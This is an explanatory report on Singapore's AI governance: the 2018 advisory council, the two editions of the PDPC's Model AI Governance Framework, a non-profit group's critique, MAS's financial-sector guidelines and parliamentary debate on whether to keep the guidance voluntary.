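The PDPC thanked thirteen bodies on the government side for their feedback, including the Attorney-General's Chambers, the Ministry of Health, the Land Transport Authority and the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore. From outside government, it thanked six technology companies (Adobe, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Facebook, Microsoft and Symantec), the software trade body BSA, the data protection group AsiaDPO, and one doctor, Steven Tucker.

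All six companies are American technology suppliers, and the list contains no bank, retailer or independent consumer organisation. The council would add members from banking and smaller firms, which were not among the named contributors. The PDPC did not publish what each contributor said, so readers cannot tell from the list whether any of them softened the text.

### The Monetary Authority of Singapore

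The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) played a larger part than the other contributors. IMDA called it "an early and active collaborator" in creating the paper. Two months earlier, MAS had also brought together a Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency (FEAT) Committee to write a guide for financial firms, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Financial Industry To Develop Guidance* (2018), which reproduces the regulator's announcement of 2 April. The committee included data and analytics executives from DBS, Standard Chartered, UOB and OCBC. Its special advisor was V.K. Rajah, who later chaired the council.

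MAS released the resulting FEAT Principles on 12 November 2018 (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles*, 2018), two months before the PDPC published the Model Framework. Like the discussion paper, the principles were guidance on responsible use. Yeong had told ITU News that sector regulators such as MAS could adapt the voluntary framework to their own industries.

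MAS has since gone further, issuing guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) describes them as supervisory expectations. They cover clear accountability, risks throughout a system's life and the use of other companies' AI, and institutions may apply them in proportion to the risks they face. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the starting date for oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for life-cycle controls. The guidelines will then apply to how an insurer that automates its travel policies manages the model, even if it bought the model from another company.

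## What the council did with its mandate

The council first met on 30 November 2018, according to ACN Newswire (2018), almost six months after the minister had announced it. The members discussed the PDPC's paper and how to improve the draft model framework. IMDA reported "many suggestions" without describing any of them, but it did say that the council as a whole had asked for broader consultation on the draft.

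### The Model Framework of January 2019

The PDPC published the first edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019, less than eight weeks after that meeting. In it, the PDPC acknowledged the council's advice and put the text forward "for consultation". Consultation is therefore the one thing the council publicly asked for and got, though the PDPC might have consulted anyway, since it had already invited comments on its paper in June.

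The framework kept the paper's two principles but made several practical changes, including to the order of the steps. In the paper, a company decided last how far to involve a human. The framework moves this step to straight after internal governance, so a company considers how much harm a decision could do before it works out how to run the system and what to tell customers.

The framework also covers data much more fully than the paper did. In the paper, the PDPC had suggested that developers score each dataset for accuracy. The framework lists eight factors that affect data quality, including the data's completeness, its age and whether anyone has edited it. It explains how an unrepresentative sample can lead to discriminatory decisions, and suggests testing a model on different demographic groups to see whether it systematically disadvantages any of them.

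The PDPC also dropped its advice that a company could tell customers less about its processes when a human remained in charge. In the framework, a system with a human in the loop has to give that person enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weights. However, the PDPC still wrote that if an employee had checked an automated decision before confirming it, the decision was no different from one made without AI, which implied that the customer had no special claim to a further review.

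None of these changes can be traced to the council, because the PDPC credited it only with advice in general. The PDPC also thanked 19 companies and trade bodies for feedback, including DBS, Microsoft and Temasek International, which all had executives on the council. A suggestion from DBS, for example, could have reached the PDPC through the council, the company's feedback or both.

### The non-profit response

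All 19 were businesses or business associations, and people outside industry soon objected. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI, made up of data scientists, AI researchers and academics, wrote a *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"*, dated 26 June 2019. Several members belonged to the non-profits DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG, and one was a research associate at the SMU centre. They had met for three months and commented on the framework paragraph by paragraph.

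The group supported the framework but thought it explained too little about what could go wrong. The PDPC had concentrated on harms of allocation, in which a system wrongly denies someone a loan or a job. The group wanted the framework to also cover harms of representation, in which a system stereotypes or ignores a group of people. Its examples included speech software that understands only American or British accents. Nobody loses a specific benefit in such a case, but the group argued that the damage to attitudes builds up and later affects decisions about loans and jobs.

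The group also found the principle of human-centricity too vague to be useful. A company that used a close understanding of smokers' preferences to advertise cigarettes to them could call its system human-centric. The group suggested asking what kind of system a well-intentioned company might build that was *not* human-centric. If that question was hard to answer, the term was too broad for governance.

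The group pointed out that an employee who chooses from an AI system's list may never see the options that a person working alone would have thought of. This made it hard to say how much human involvement should excuse a company from reviewing a decision again. The group thought this should depend partly on whether the system was explainable and whether the employee had understood how it produced the options.

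The sharpest criticism concerned the framework's only full case study. UCARE.AI, a Singapore healthcare company that had also given the PDPC feedback, had built a system to estimate patients' bills at four hospitals. According to the case study, automation made human bias less likely and "effectively negated" discrimination based on income or insurance cover. The group replied that the first claim could apply to almost any automated prediction system, and that the case study gave no evidence for the second. Even without income data, the system might discriminate using something closely related to income. The case study also named nobody at the company as responsible for AI.

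The group asked the PDPC to seek out academics and civil society, and suggested citizen juries, in which members of the public study a question and give their views. It also wanted companies to accept responsibility for avoiding harm to society, in addition to winning consumers' confidence.

### The second edition and its companions

The PDPC published the second edition on 21 January 2020, again in Davos and with the council's advice. It thanked 38 individuals and organisations, twice as many as before, including the Non-Profit Working Group.

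Several of the group's practical points have counterparts in the new text, which no longer includes the UCARE.AI case study or the sentence that treated a human-checked decision as no different from a non-AI decision. The PDPC also suggested giving customers a way to contest certain decisions that affect them. The group had asked for AI outputs to meet at least the same ethical standards as human ones, and the PDPC adopted a narrower version, under which companies would apply the same standards of disclosure to both. It also listed what a company should find out from its AI suppliers, such as where the training data came from and what the suppliers had done about bias.

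The PDPC partly met the group's request for more on technical safety. It added a passage on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with faulty or unexpected input. The passage recommends that companies consider adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail. But the framework still did not cover catastrophic failure caused by cyberattacks, which the group had wanted it to address.

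The larger requests had little effect. The paragraph on the risks of AI and the definition of human-centricity are almost word for word the same in both editions. The group had wanted the framework to cover AI of every kind, including systems that follow hand-written rules, but the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* now described itself as "mainly applicable to machine learning models". It still excluded companies that only update off-the-shelf software that happens to include AI, although the group had argued that they needed guidance too. It also lacked the kind of statement on companies' responsibility to society that the group had proposed.

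Even where the text came closer to the group's views, the group may not have caused the change. In his foreword, Iswaran credited both the experience of companies using AI and feedback from expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD. The OECD's recommendations, which the working group had quoted, already called for robust systems.

The second edition was also more softly worded in many places, a change that the PDPC's own summary of updates does not mention. In 2019 companies "should provide" general information on whether they used AI, and in 2020 the PDPC "encouraged" them to do so. The advice on channels for feedback and review changed in the same way. For safety-critical systems, the first edition said that companies should ensure that a person could take control, while the second said that it "would be prudent" to do so. The framework was voluntary in both editions, so companies'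 legal duties did not change, but a customer or journalist who wanted to hold a company to it had weaker wording to cite. It is not known whether the council asked for the softer wording, opposed it or never discussed it.

The PDPC and IMDA issued two companion documents with the second edition. The Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations, which they developed with the World Economic Forum, helps companies compare their practices with the framework. Its more than 60 contributors included KPMG, Mastercard and Visa, according to IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020). The Compendium of Use Cases describes how companies of different sizes and sectors had put the framework into practice.

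The second edition itself contains shorter examples, one of which shows how much the framework leaves to a company's judgement. Grab, a ride-hailing company, used AI to match drivers with passengers and had to make more than 5,000 matches a minute. It decided to keep humans out of the loop because nobody could review so many matches in time and a poor match seldom endangered anyone's life. The PDPC had just added practicality to the factors a company could weigh, alongside the type of harm and whether it was reversible. Grab's reasoning is sensible, but the example does not discuss what poor matches might do to drivers' earnings.

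### The government's account to Parliament

Two weeks after the second edition appeared, Murali Pillai asked about the commercial use of data taken without people's knowledge or consent. The answer was the fullest official account of the council's work.

In its written answer of 3 February 2020, MCI said that the council had "made a good start" in helping organisations improve their AI governance. It said the council had advised on both editions of the Model Framework and contributed to the two companion documents. It also said that a "wide range of organisations" was already using the framework, but gave no number.

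This answer covered AI governance but did not address data taken without consent. Pillai's subject was within the council's remit, which covered data as well as AI, and consent was central to the review of the PDPA that Iswaran had described when he announced the council. The Model Framework does not address the problem either. It tells companies to know where their data came from and refers them to other guides on data sharing. MCI did not mention any work by the council on the problem Pillai raised.

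The table compares the tasks that IMDA and Yeong set out in 2018 with the public record.

| Task | Public record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with frameworks and voluntary codes | Advice on two editions of the Model Framework and input to two companion documents; no separate code of practice in MCI's account | Partly done |
| Guide the SMU research programme | MCI reported in 2020 that the council was doing so | Done, according to MCI |
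| Engage company ethics boards and consumer advocates | MCI mentioned industry and "the community", but neither ethics boards nor consumer advocates | Partly done |
| Engage investors | None | No public trace |
| Set up two expert panels | None after the promise of June 2018 | No public trace |
| Advise on whether regulation or new law is needed | No published recommendation | No public trace |

The council did most of its visible work on the Model Framework. Tan, then head of the PDPC, had said in July 2018 that the council would also produce "voluntary industry codes", but the government's later accounts describe general guidance for all sectors. MAS issued the industry-specific principles for finance.

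"No public trace" means different things in the last three rows. The expert panels probably never existed. Conversations with investors could easily have taken place in private. The council may have given a good deal of advice on legislation, which would have gone into reports that the government did not publish. In 2020, IMDA still listed making recommendations to the government on ethical and legal issues as one of the council's functions.

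### The council's status since 2020

IMDA's 2020 fact sheet puts the council's membership at eleven, as in 2018, but does not name the members. The ministry still referred to the council in the present tense in 2023. On 21 April, MCI (2023) told Parliament that it engaged industry and international counterparts on AI through "our Advisory Council" and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body. MCI (2023) repeated this on 9 May in reply to Tan Wu Meng's question about ChatGPT and GPT-4.

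In 2020 the ministry credited the council with specific documents. By 2023 it was describing a smaller role, mentioning the council only as a way to keep in touch with industry and follow developments. Neither answer includes a recent meeting, a piece of advice or the name of a member.

The answer of 9 May 2023 is the latest known ministerial reference to the council as a working body, though later ones may exist. No announcement of its dissolution, of new members or of a new chair has been found. The council could still be meeting, or it could have lapsed without an announcement, which can easily happen to a body with no statute and no published term. The OECD's catalogue entry, updated in July 2024, is weak evidence that the council was still active.

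In February 2026 the government announced a National AI Council, which the Prime Minister chairs. It is a different body from the 2018 council, whose members were outside advisers. The announcement does not in itself show that the older council has ended.

### Whether the guidance stayed voluntary

The voluntary approach continued after the council was no longer visibly active. In March 2020, MCI told Parliament that it had no immediate plans to legislate and promised to watch developments abroad. By April 2023, the European Union and China had both proposed rules for AI, and He Ting Ru, a member of Parliament, asked whether Singapore was reviewing its approach and when any regulation might come. MCI promised to keep the approach under review but gave no date for regulation.

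It cited the Model Framework instead, along with AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to test their own systems, which had attracted interest from more than 50 companies. MCI named DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft as companies that had adopted the framework. Executives from DBS and Microsoft had served on the council, which fits the idea that companies more readily adopt guidance they helped write, but four examples chosen by the ministry are weak evidence for it. The framework also lets companies adopt only the parts they consider relevant, so "adopted" could mean anything from a thorough overhaul to a few new procedures.

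The government has since applied the same method to newer technology. In January 2026 it released a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. In July, *Singapore introduces generative AI guidelines on use of personal data, chatbots* (Thirunagaran, 2026) reported on guidelines about what personal information companies may use in AI models and how they should tell users about it.

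Members of Parliament have repeatedly pressed MDDI on whether it will replace voluntary guidance with binding rules. On 6 May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework for agents from a voluntary code into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). In July Alex Yeo quoted the promise in the government's updated national AI strategy to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and asked which risks would meet that test. He also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about employment. In August Cai Yinzhou asked about mandatory requirements for systems that act without human review, and MDDI referred him to the January framework for guidance to developers.

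In 2018 the PDPC asked companies to consider disclosure to consumers. Disclosure was still voluntary under IMDA's new transparency guidelines for chatbots, so on 8 September 2026 Cassandra Lee asked MDDI whether it was considering mandatory disclosure for sensitive uses, such as those involving healthcare, children or personal data.

Finance has moved further than other sectors. MAS, which regulates banks and insurers, issued AI risk guidelines in October 2026, and a firm that ignores them risks action by the regulator.
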